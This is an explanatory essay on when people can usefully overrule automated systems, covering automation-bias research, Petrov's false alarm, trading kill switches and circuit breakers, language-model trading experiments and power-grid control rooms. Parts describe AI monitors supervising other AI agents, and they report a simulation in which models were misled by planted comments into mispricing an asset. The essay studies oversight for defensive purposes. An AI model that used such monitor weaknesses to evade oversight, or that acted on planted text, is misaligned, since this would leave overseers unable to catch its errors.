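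Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials is close to what the design would produce if the researchers included people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline using a risk score. When the software displayed a wrong score, the staff were less likely to follow it, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a trial at Georgia State University in which about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked. It also cites an experiment in which people were less likely to step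 in when recommendations were least accurate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reports that judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased the number in jail.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov commanded the overnight shift at Serpukhov-15, a bunker where the Soviet military monitored its early-warning satellites. The system reported one incoming American nuclear missile, then four more. According to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), Petrov's job was to alert his superiors. He reported a false alarm instead, and he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

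NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* attributes Petrov's decision to a gut feeling, but in later interviews he also gave reasons. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. A human override is most likely to help when the person has information that the computer does not use, as Petrov did.

It is less certain that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, as is popularly claimed. The Soviet Union planned mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on its territory. False alarms were fairly common, and the military had procedures for checking them. A report of an attack from Petrov might have frightened the leadership at a tense time, but it probably would not have led to a missile launch by itself.

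One case can prove that a person may rightly overrule a machine under great pressure, but not how often people would. Nobody can calculate h, because there is no full count of the false alerts that Soviet officers faced. Nobody can calculate f either, because no real attack ever came, so even an officer who dismissed every alert without looking would have been right every time.

### Who gets the blame

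Petrov later said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm. Operators notice such reprimands, and the prospect of blame affects whether they intervene.

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can end up taking the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, because the person shields the technology and its makers from blame as a car's crumple zone shields the people inside from the force of a crash.

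In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software failed to classify her consistently, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but Uber had also relied on a person to stay alert in a car that seldom needed help. Bainbridge had warned about this arrangement 35 years earlier.

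People also judge harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. An engineer who wrongly stops a grid AI causes an outage that is logged under their name. If they let the AI take a bad action, the mistake is attributed to the software, and perhaps nobody will ask whether the engineer should have stopped it.

Suppose a wrong override costs a grid company £10,000 and a missed error costs it £100,000. By the alarm threshold formula, the company wants its engineers to intervene whenever the chance of an error is above 10,000 / 110,000, or about 9%. But if an engineer expects a wrong override to damage their career five times as much as a missed error would, their own threshold is 5/6, or about 83%. When the chance of an error is between 9% and 83%, the engineer will not intervene, even though the company would want the system stopped.

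Pressure can also lead people to override the machine. Judges may end up in the newspapers if someone they release commits a crime, but rarely for detaining someone needlessly. Fear of blame could help explain why judges overrode so many recommendations for release.

*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop. That is reasonable if the accountable person is the executive who chose the system and decided how many people would watch it. If the bank instead holds an analyst with four seconds for each payment accountable, the analyst becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little chance to prevent.

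### Making overrides faster and more accurate

Drills can maintain skills and test whether people meet the time condition. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. Supervisors can also plant errors during ordinary work. Airport security software, for example, inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Planted errors give an employer an estimate of h, which few organisations otherwise have.

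The programming experiment offers some support for this. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain some of the improvement. The effect of a single visible failure seems to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an annual drill would do little for everyday attention. For rarer crises, some of the Bank of England's advisers proposed war games that test how systems respond to unfamiliar data.

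A clearer display is a less reliable remedy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check a web-browsing agent's work. The 12 participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Asking for fewer approvals may help more. Hyrax notes that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests they read the plans.

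Staged alarms give a person more time to respond by starting early and ending with an action that needs no approval. In the fraud example, the bank could alert the duty manager when unexplained losses reach £20,000, hold large payments at £50,000, and switch to fixed rules at £80,000 unless the manager objects. At £4,000 a minute, losses reach these levels after 5, 12.5 and 20 minutes. If the manager is asleep or unsure, the loss still stays within the limit. Staged alarms need a fallback that is safe to start automatically and an early alarm that doesn't go off every day.

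To reduce the fear of blame, an operator could promise not to discipline anyone for a reasonable, good-faith override that turned out to be wrong, and review missed errors as closely as wrong overrides. Evidence from aviation suggests that a promise alone is not enough. Many airlines tell pilots that they will not be punished for abandoning a landing, yet the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews abandon only about 3% of the approaches that break the rules for a stable landing. Pilots who continue usually land safely, so they learn that continuing is fine.

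AI monitors that alert people are the most promising remedy, because they raise the share of errors among the cases people review. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct actions in the system that is wrong in 100 of 10,000 actions. People then see 90 errors and 495 false alarms, so about 15% of the flagged cases are errors, well above the 5.9% break-even point. If people still catch 80% of the errors they see and wrongly overrule 5% of the correct actions, the total falls to about 53 mistakes, compared with 100 with no review and 515 when people review everything.

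How much human override improves the outcome depends on how many false alarms the monitor raises. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five AI models as live supervisors of other AI agents. Two inexpensive models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, prevented the most damage after a deduction for interruptions. Four of the five rarely interfered with the 25 runs that were going well, but GPT-6 Luna interrupted eight of them. A monitor that flagged correct actions at that rate would send people about 3,170 false alarms along with the 90 real errors. Fewer than 3% of the flagged cases would be errors, and if overriding a correct action did as much harm as missing an error, people would again do more harm than good.

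A monitor's errors also have to differ from those of the system it checks. If both use the same model or the same data, the monitor will tend to approve the system's worst mistakes.

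## How trading is stopped, and by whom

A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a supervisor takes to read one alarm. Trading firms and exchanges therefore set most of their stops in advance and leave people the decisions that can wait a few minutes. Several organisations operate these stops, so one may catch a fault that another misses.

| Stop | Who holds it | What sets it off | What it affects |
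|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Trading firm | An order that is too large, badly priced or a duplicate | That order |
| Kill switch | Trading firm, sometimes the exchange | Usually a person's decision | A firm's waiting orders |
| Price band | Exchange | A sharp move in one price | Trading in that share or contract |
| Power to cancel trades | Exchange | Its managers' judgement, under its rules | Trades already made |
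| Market-wide circuit breaker | Exchanges, under rules the regulator approves | A large fall in a share index | All share trading |

Most investors can wait 15 minutes to sell a share, so pausing a market is usually safer than pausing a power grid. But a firm that has bought shares and not yet made the matching sale is exposed to price changes until trading resumes. If many firms pull out at once, anyone who still has to sell will find few buyers.

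### What a firm must be able to stop

American brokers with direct access to an exchange must follow Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires controls that reject an order if it would take the broker or a customer past a preset total credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. The broker must keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't raise its own limit. The chief executive certifies the controls every year.

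The European Union has similar rules, known as RTS 6, and Britain kept the text when it left. Under the article headed *Kill functionality*, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. Firms asked whether this required a single button. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a mixture of switches and procedures would do, provided a single decision by the firm could withdraw every order at once.

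A kill switch withdraws orders that nobody has yet accepted, but the firm still owns whatever it has already bought. The rules also depend on somebody choosing sensible thresholds. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the American brokerage industry's own regulator, lists setting unreasonable limits among firms' failings, along with letting an exchange set the limits for them.

### Knight Capital's missing stop

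In July 2012 the American broker Knight Capital installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to market. A technician missed the eighth, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). That server still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders carried the signal that used to switch it on. The function was supposed to send out small orders until they had filled a customer's larger one, but Knight had since moved the counter that stopped it and had not retested the function.

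On 1 August, 212 customer orders activated the old function. In 45 minutes, Knight's system sent out millions of orders and traded 397 million shares, leaving the firm with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of about $10.2 million for each of the 45 minutes. The final loss depended on the prices at which it could close those positions.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained shares piled up, and at the average rate the account would have passed it in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but could not quickly tell where they came from.

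Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the fault while the system kept sending orders. While trying to fix the problem, the team made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them.

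Knight already had the technology to limit its losses, because one of its trading groups automatically shut down some strategies when they breached a loss limit. Shutting down the order system after one minute might have kept the loss to about $10 million. Instead Knight needed an emergency rescue by investors, paid a $12 million penalty to the SEC and merged with a competitor the following year.

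### Citigroup's 711 warnings

Citigroup had many controls for stopping trades on 2 May 2022, when a trader in London meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value, and created a $444 billion order.

The order produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window, which displayed 18 lines at a time. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of the alerts were hard blocks. The rest were soft alerts, which the trader dismissed and which could be dismissed without scrolling down to read them. The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the basket and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The Prudential Regulation Authority puts that remainder at $196 billion.

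Citigroup's London desk, unlike its New York desk, had no hard block on the total value of a basket. London's hard limit of $2 billion applied to each share separately, so a basket of several hundred shares could pass even if its total value was far too large. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million.

People were also monitoring the orders. The usual team was on leave, and the colleague covering for it did not pass on 284 alerts about oversized orders. Another team's software filtered out nearly all of the warnings it received. That team emailed a colleague 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The trader had noticed the mistake without their help, after seeing a large and growing loss of shares on a screen that should have shown a gain.

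Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in the 14 minutes before the trader cancelled, and several European indices dropped for a few minutes. The two regulators fined the bank a total of £61.6 million. The damage could have been far worse, but the algorithm was meant to spread its sales over the day, whereas Knight's software bought and sold as fast as it could. Other controls also suspended many of Citigroup's orders, and less than 1% of what reached the algorithm was sold.

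One of the controls that did work suspended sales of a share once its price had moved too far. In March 2020 staff had raised the trigger from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it again until after the error, more than two years later. The Prudential Regulation Authority thinks a 5% trigger would have made the mistaken sale much smaller. A firm that loosens a limit in a crisis could give the new setting an expiry date so that it doesn't stay in place unreviewed.

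### What an exchange can stop or undo

Exchanges can stop trading in a share without knowing why its price is moving. In the United States, they keep the price of most large companies' shares within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes, with a wider band near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

They adopted these bands after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. During the fall, software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. American regulators later reported that selling pressure eased during the pause and prices steadied afterwards. The pause may not have been the only reason prices steadied, but no person could have approved it in time.

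An exchange can also cancel a firm's orders. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, which the FCA carries in its handbook, requires a kill switch that the exchange can use when a member cannot delete its own orders for technical reasons, or when the order book fills with mistaken duplicates. The regulation also lets an exchange cancel completed trades if its own volatility controls break down. This is a more serious step, because it takes away a profit that somebody had made.

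The London Metal Exchange (LME) stopped trading in its whole nickel market in March 2022. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up the price of nickel, and Tsingshan, a Chinese metals company, had bet heavily on a fall. On 7 March the price closed at about $48,000 a tonne. Early the next morning it passed $100,000.

The LME suspended trading at 8:15 am and later cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion. It acted because, at the new prices, its clearing house would have had to demand almost $20 billion in margin, and it feared that several members would default. Margin is the cash that a clearing house collects from traders whose positions are losing money.

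Two firms that had sold nickel at the high prices sued the LME for cancelling their trades. The hedge fund Elliott claimed about $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street about $15 million. The High Court rejected their case in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in October 2024. The LME's rules let it cancel trades when it considered this appropriate, and the judges found that it had used this power lawfully and rationally. They did not have to decide whether it had made the best choice.

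The FCA found that only junior staff had been on duty as the price surged earlier that night. They did not alert senior colleagues in time, and they suspended the exchange's price bands, which helped the price rise faster. The FCA fined the LME £9.2 million in March 2025.

The LME switched off an automatic control and then had to take the much more drastic step of cancelling trades. This use of discretion may well have prevented a chain of defaults, and a fixed rule written in calmer times might not have allowed it. But the cost fell on traders who had followed the rules and could not have known that their trades would be cancelled. The LME has since introduced daily price limits, so traders know in advance how far a price can move before trading is restricted.

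### Whether circuit breakers calm markets

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after October 1987, when the Dow Jones fell 22.6% in a day. Under the current version, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These falls trigger a halt only before 3:25 pm. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day, whatever the time.

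The case for a circuit breaker is that a pause lets people check the news, raise cash and decide whether to buy at the lower price. The main objection is the "magnet effect". Investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it locks them in, pushing the price towards the trigger.

China's experience in January 2016 seemed to show that a circuit breaker can speed up a fall in prices. Its new breaker halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 4 January, the breaker's first day, the index hit the first trigger and then reached the second within about seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January it took only a minute or two after reopening, and the market closed before 10 am. Regulators suspended the breaker that night. The breaker did not cause the whole fall, because bad economic news and fear of sales by large shareholders were already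 pushing prices down. But after the first halt, investors had a reason to sell quickly, since a further drop of two percentage points would close the market.

In October 1997, a fall in the Dow triggered a half-hour halt in US trading, and within half an hour of reopening the index had fallen far enough to close the market for the day. Regulators then set the triggers further apart. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, explains how a circuit breaker can make a halt more likely. In the paper's model, prices become more volatile as they approach the trigger.

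The best recent test came in March 2020, when fear of the pandemic set off the American breaker on four days:

| Date | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 am | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

Prices ended below the trigger on three of the four days, so the halts did not reverse the falls. But the market never fell as far as 13%, and there was no rush to sell like the one in China. A working group of exchanges and other market firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. The exchanges were partly assessing their own system, though, and nobody can know how those four days would have gone without a breaker. The evidence suggests that a well-spaced breaker can interrupt a panic without making it much worse, but it can't prevent a fall that bad news justifies.

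### How language models behave as traders

Whether AI traders would need different stops depends partly on whether they would rush to sell at the same time. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested this by repeating an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what others have bought and sold, and decides whether to buy, sell or do nothing. A trader who ignores the hint to copy the majority is herding. Hansen and Lee replaced the human traders with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

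The models followed their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They traded the same way whatever their hint in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people. When the models did so, they traded against the crowd.

That sounds reassuring, but the models often got there by making a mistake. In one case the price had fallen to 15.52 after a run of sales, and a model with a bad hint decided to buy. It reasoned that a bad hint still left a 30% chance of a value of 100, so the asset was worth 30. But the price already reflected what earlier traders knew. Combining a 15.52% chance with a bad hint gives

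(0.3 × 0.1552) / (0.3 × 0.1552 + 0.7 × 0.8448) ≈ 0.073

so the asset was worth about 7, and the model should have sold.

The four models, all now old, could also learn to herd. In one version of the game, copying others was the most profitable choice in 82% of decisions. After Hansen and Lee told the models when copying was profitable, the models herded in 47% of all decisions, and their average profits roughly quadrupled. A trading firm would presumably adjust its models for profit too. The models were also sensitive to how information was presented. When red stood for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, though the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected.

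Each trader in this experiment had its own hint, but real firms may use similar models to read the same news, and they can then crowd into the same trades without copying each other. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and measured how similar what remained was across models. More capable pairs of models acted more alike, and it made no detectable difference whether the same company had built both.

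This matters because independent quirks cancel out in a large market, while shared ones do not. If each model's remainder has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average across N models is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding more models shrinks the part of the variance specific to each model, but not the part they share. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, of which 0.010 was shared. Ten models would bring the total down to about 0.011, and even a thousand could not bring it below 0.010. A regulator who made firms buy from different suppliers might therefore gain less than expected.

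Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market for one asset. As models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, prices tracked the true value more closely, because the models spotted mispricing and traded against it. The effect reversed when, in each round, every model received the same eight comments claiming that the asset's published fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up only of models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in the test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

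The simulation is better evidence about shared misinformation than about capability. The comments told the models to trade on the lower value, so the design itself caused some of the damage, and real traders rarely all receive the same false story with nothing to contradict it. The finding on capability rests on 21 overlapping pairs drawn from only seven models. The analysis also counts any shared response to trends or analysts' opinions as unexplained similarity, even when the response is sensible. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may be harder to fool or even more alike.

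The stops inside firms would miss a crowd of this kind, but falling prices would still trigger price bands and market-wide breakers, whatever the cause. A pause would help only if somebody used it to correct the false story. Otherwise, the same models would read it again when trading resumed.

A joint project by the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's Bundesbank should provide a more detailed test in simulated markets. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes how the project compares AI agents with portfolio managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to learn how the agents interpret information, respond to constraints over time and come to make similar decisions. In June 2026 BIS listed the project as ongoing, with no results yet.

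### Whether AI traders need their own brake

In a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does is "unlikely to be realistic". If an agent placed 10,000 orders a day and a person spent only five seconds on each, too little time for a real review, the approvals would still take almost 14 hours.

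Breeden instead asked whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do. One possibility was a market-wide guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Another was to build public policy goals into the agents' objectives. Breeden presented both as ideas to explore in the simulations, and did not propose a rule or say who would have the authority to trigger the guardrail.

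The existing rules on algorithmic trading arguably already cover the risk. Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 apply whether an order comes from a language model, a simple formula or a human trader, and an order for $444 billion would be a mistake from any of them. The Bank has defended this general approach. In a letter to Parliament in April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Breeden said that the Bank's prudential regulator had taken steps to keep its rules flexible and effective, and was keeping under review whether AI needed further guardrails.

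It may also be some time before AI agents trade widely on their own. Breeden said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In November, St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reported that traders expected the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them in work for a while, though traders have an interest in believing this. American regulators are less sure that the current rules are enough. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reports that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures markets, scheduled a panel for 28 October on whether and how its rules should apply to autonomous agents.

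The argument against a special rule for AI is convincing when the fault is in one firm. Knight and Citigroup needed limits that worked, and a special rule for AI would not have provided them. The argument is weaker when many agents make the same mistake, because market-wide circuit breakers act only after a 7% fall, and they halt trading for everyone.

A brake for AI traders alone could act earlier and leave human traders free to buy. To use it, regulators would need to know which orders came from AI agents and which agents shared a model. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to trace an order to an algorithm, but two firms' algorithms may rely on the same language model without either firm knowing. The brake could also backfire if agents had become most of the market's buyers as well as its sellers, because switching them all off in a falling market would leave the remaining sellers with almost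 nobody to sell to.

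## Who can overrule automation in a power control room

A power grid has to balance supply and demand at all times, so it can't pause the way an exchange can stop trading for 15 minutes. Control room staff who overrule a machine therefore have to do something in its place, such as starting a power station, switching a line or cutting off customers. Engineers call it load shedding when some customers are cut off to keep the whole grid from collapsing.

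### Relays, software and people

| Time available | What acts | What it does | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundredths of a second to a few seconds | Relays | Disconnect faulty lines, shed load when frequency falls | They choose the settings beforehand |
| Seconds to minutes | Dispatch software | Adjusts power stations' output | They can suspend or correct it |
| Minutes to hours | Operators | Switch lines, call up power stations, order load shedding | They decide |

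When generation falls short, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency drops with them. At first it drops at roughly this rate:

hertz lost per second = normal frequency × shortfall / (2 × H)

The shortfall is the share of demand that generators are failing to meet. H measures inertia as the number of seconds that the energy stored in the spinning machines could replace their full output. On a North American grid, which runs at 60 hertz, a 10% shortfall with an H of 5 seconds makes the frequency fall by 0.6 hertz per second. It would reach 59.3 hertz, where Texas relays start cutting off customers, in about 1.2 seconds, which is too soon for anyone to approve the cuts.

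The North American standard on automatic load shedding, PRC-006, makes planners design for a shortfall of up to 25%, calculated as

(load − generation) / load

Planners have to show in simulations that the relays would keep the frequency within set limits, and repeat the assessment at least every five years. The companies that own the relays must then install the settings the planners chose. In 2021, Texas relays were set to cut 5% of demand when the frequency fell to 59.3 hertz, another 10% at 58.9 and another 10% at 58.5. An operator can later reconnect the customers who lost power, but has no realistic chance of stopping the relays.

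### A duty to act and a duty to obey

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's reliability standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission operator to keep its area reliable, by acting directly or by instructing others. Power station operators and local distribution companies must obey these instructions unless the action is physically impossible or would break safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. Financial loss is not a listed exception. If they can't comply, they must report it.

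A second standard, IRO-001-4, covers reliability coordinators, who oversee several operators' areas. In the version NERC submitted for approval, a coordinator must act or give instructions, and the companies below it must obey, with the same exceptions. FERC's *Order No. 817* (2015) approved the revised families of standards that both rules belong to. Canadian provinces adopt the standards on their own timetables, and AESO's *Transmission Operations* lists January 2028 as the start date for Alberta's version of TOP-001-6.

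An earlier version of TOP-001 gave transmission operators "clear decision-making authority" to take whatever action was needed. The current version requires them to act, which is stronger because a company can't defend inaction by saying it was free to wait. But the obligation falls on the company, and the company's own procedures determine whether the engineer on shift has override authority and can black out a suburb without phoning a manager.

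TOP-001-6 explicitly gives the people on shift one power, the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment. If an AI adviser counts as part of that equipment, its supplier should not be able to update it during a heatwave without their consent. The standard doesn't mention AI, so an operator would be wise to write that requirement into the contract.

The standard also requires an assessment of the grid's condition at least every 30 minutes, and a warning to neighbours when monitoring tools fail for that long. The August 2003 blackout in North America helps explain these requirements.

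### Ohio, 2003: authority without information

At 2:14 pm on 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed without alerting staff. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three high-voltage lines near Cleveland sagged into trees and disconnected. Neighbouring companies and a nuclear plant phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff had no alarms on their screens and were slow to believe the callers. The regional coordinator's computer model of the grid was also down for part of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had forgotten to switch its automatic runs back on.

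Each lost line pushed more power onto those that remained. The US-Canadian task force that investigated concluded that FirstEnergy could have averted the wider blackout by shedding about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05 pm, 24 minutes after the third line failed. Nobody gave the order because nobody in the control room understood how bad things were.

Just before 4:06, a relay disconnected another major line, which had no fault. Heavy current and low voltage had registered as a short circuit. The disconnection started a cascade that cut power to some 50 million people within minutes. Regulators later required companies to set such relays so that they don't trip merely because a line is heavily loaded.

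The delay came in detecting and understanding the problem, so more authority would not have helped much. Relays that shed load when the voltage drops might have helped, since they do not depend on a control room's alarms. An AI monitor might also have helped if it had run separately from the system that failed.

### Texas, 2021: minutes to spare

Texas operators had the information they needed during the grid emergency of 15 February 2021. Extreme cold was freezing power stations and gas equipment while demand for heating rose sharply. At about 1:20 am the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered its first load shedding, which cuts power to some customers to reduce demand. Generators kept failing, and the grid's frequency soon fell below 59.4 hertz. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays protecting the remaining power stations could have begun to disconnect them, and the whole grid might have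 collapsed.

It stayed there for four minutes and 23 seconds. ERCOT's staff ordered a series of cuts that reached 10,500 megawatts within about an hour of the first order, and the frequency recovered from a low of 59.302 hertz, just above the level at which relays would have started shedding load automatically. Later that day the total reached about 20,000 megawatts, the largest manually ordered load shedding in US history.

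It worked because reserves slowed the fall and gave people minutes instead of seconds to act, and because they could order cuts without first finding out why each power station had failed. Choosing whom to cut off went much worse. ERCOT gave each local utility a share of the cuts, and the utilities picked the circuits. They had planned to rotate the outages, but they had to cut so much power and protect so many circuits serving hospitals and other critical sites that many homes had no power for days. Some utilities also cut power to gas facilities whose owners had not registered them as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

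The revised emergency standard, EOP-011-4, deals with some of this. NERC's *Statement on February FERC Open Meeting* says that the standard and a related one on planning address three recommendations from the inquiry into the outages. EOP-011-4 requires operators to identify critical gas facilities. It also requires them, as far as they can, to keep the circuits they cut by hand separate from those that relays cut automatically, because relays can't shed load on circuits that operators have already cut.

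The state's Public Utility Commission overruled a different automated system, ERCOT's pricing software. The software counted customers without power as having no demand, so prices fell well below the cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour during the worst shortage in the state's history. On 15 February the commission ordered ERCOT to correct this, which pushed prices to the cap, then also the state's value of lost load. The commission's reasoning was sound, but higher prices couldn't bring frozen power stations back online.

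ERCOT kept prices at the cap until the morning of 19 February, about 32 hours after it had stopped ordering load shedding. The independent market monitor first estimated that the extra hours had cost buyers $16 billion. Companies challenged the commission's orders, but the Texas Supreme Court upheld them in 2024. Engineers could use the grid's frequency to judge when to stop cutting power, but they had no similar measure for when to end the price override. An expiry time might have saved buyers a great deal of money.

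### Spain and Portugal, 2025: no time at all

On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without power. A panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, wrote the final official report. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, two experts from unaffected grid operators led the panel's 49 members, who also included staff of the Spanish and Portuguese operators. The panel looked for technical causes and assigned no blame.

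The problem was high voltage, which load shedding doesn't fix. Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Too much reactive power raises voltage. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb some of it.

In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the 472-page report, explains that Spanish and French operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. These steps worked, but they also raised the voltage. During the swings the voltage had at times been low, so Spanish operators had disconnected some reactors. Then events moved quickly:

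| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:22 | The second episode of swings ends |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
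| 12:33:24 | The last link to France is lost |

Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and caused the next one to disconnect. Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, and some generators only had to stay connected up to that voltage. Others disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

Once the voltage started to climb, operators had 57 seconds before the first large loss of generation and 22 more before the grid lost synchronism. The slides accompanying ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) show that about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand and could not do so in time.

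The operators' last real opportunity to act was in the ten minutes after 12:22, when they could have reconnected reactors as a precaution. But by 12:32 the voltage had settled below 420 kilovolts, well inside Spain's limit, so they had little reason to hurry. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade, though it is less clear whether the idle reactors alone would have been enough. Planners could have provided more reserves the day before by scheduling more power stations able to control voltage. Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout* reports that a Spanish government inquiry had already blamed both conventional power stations and "bad planning" by the grid operator. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said that the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy, according to PV Tech's *Combination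 of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had built it for shortages of generation, and disconnecting customers reduces the load on lines, which tends to raise the voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that more inertia would not have kept the two countries synchronised with the rest of the European grid either.

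The panel recommends switching the reactors automatically and updating defence plans so they react to fast changes in voltage. This rightly takes a decision away from control room staff. A controller that connects a reactor above a set voltage doesn't need AI, and connecting one by mistake usually does far less harm than cutting off a town.

### What AI does in control rooms

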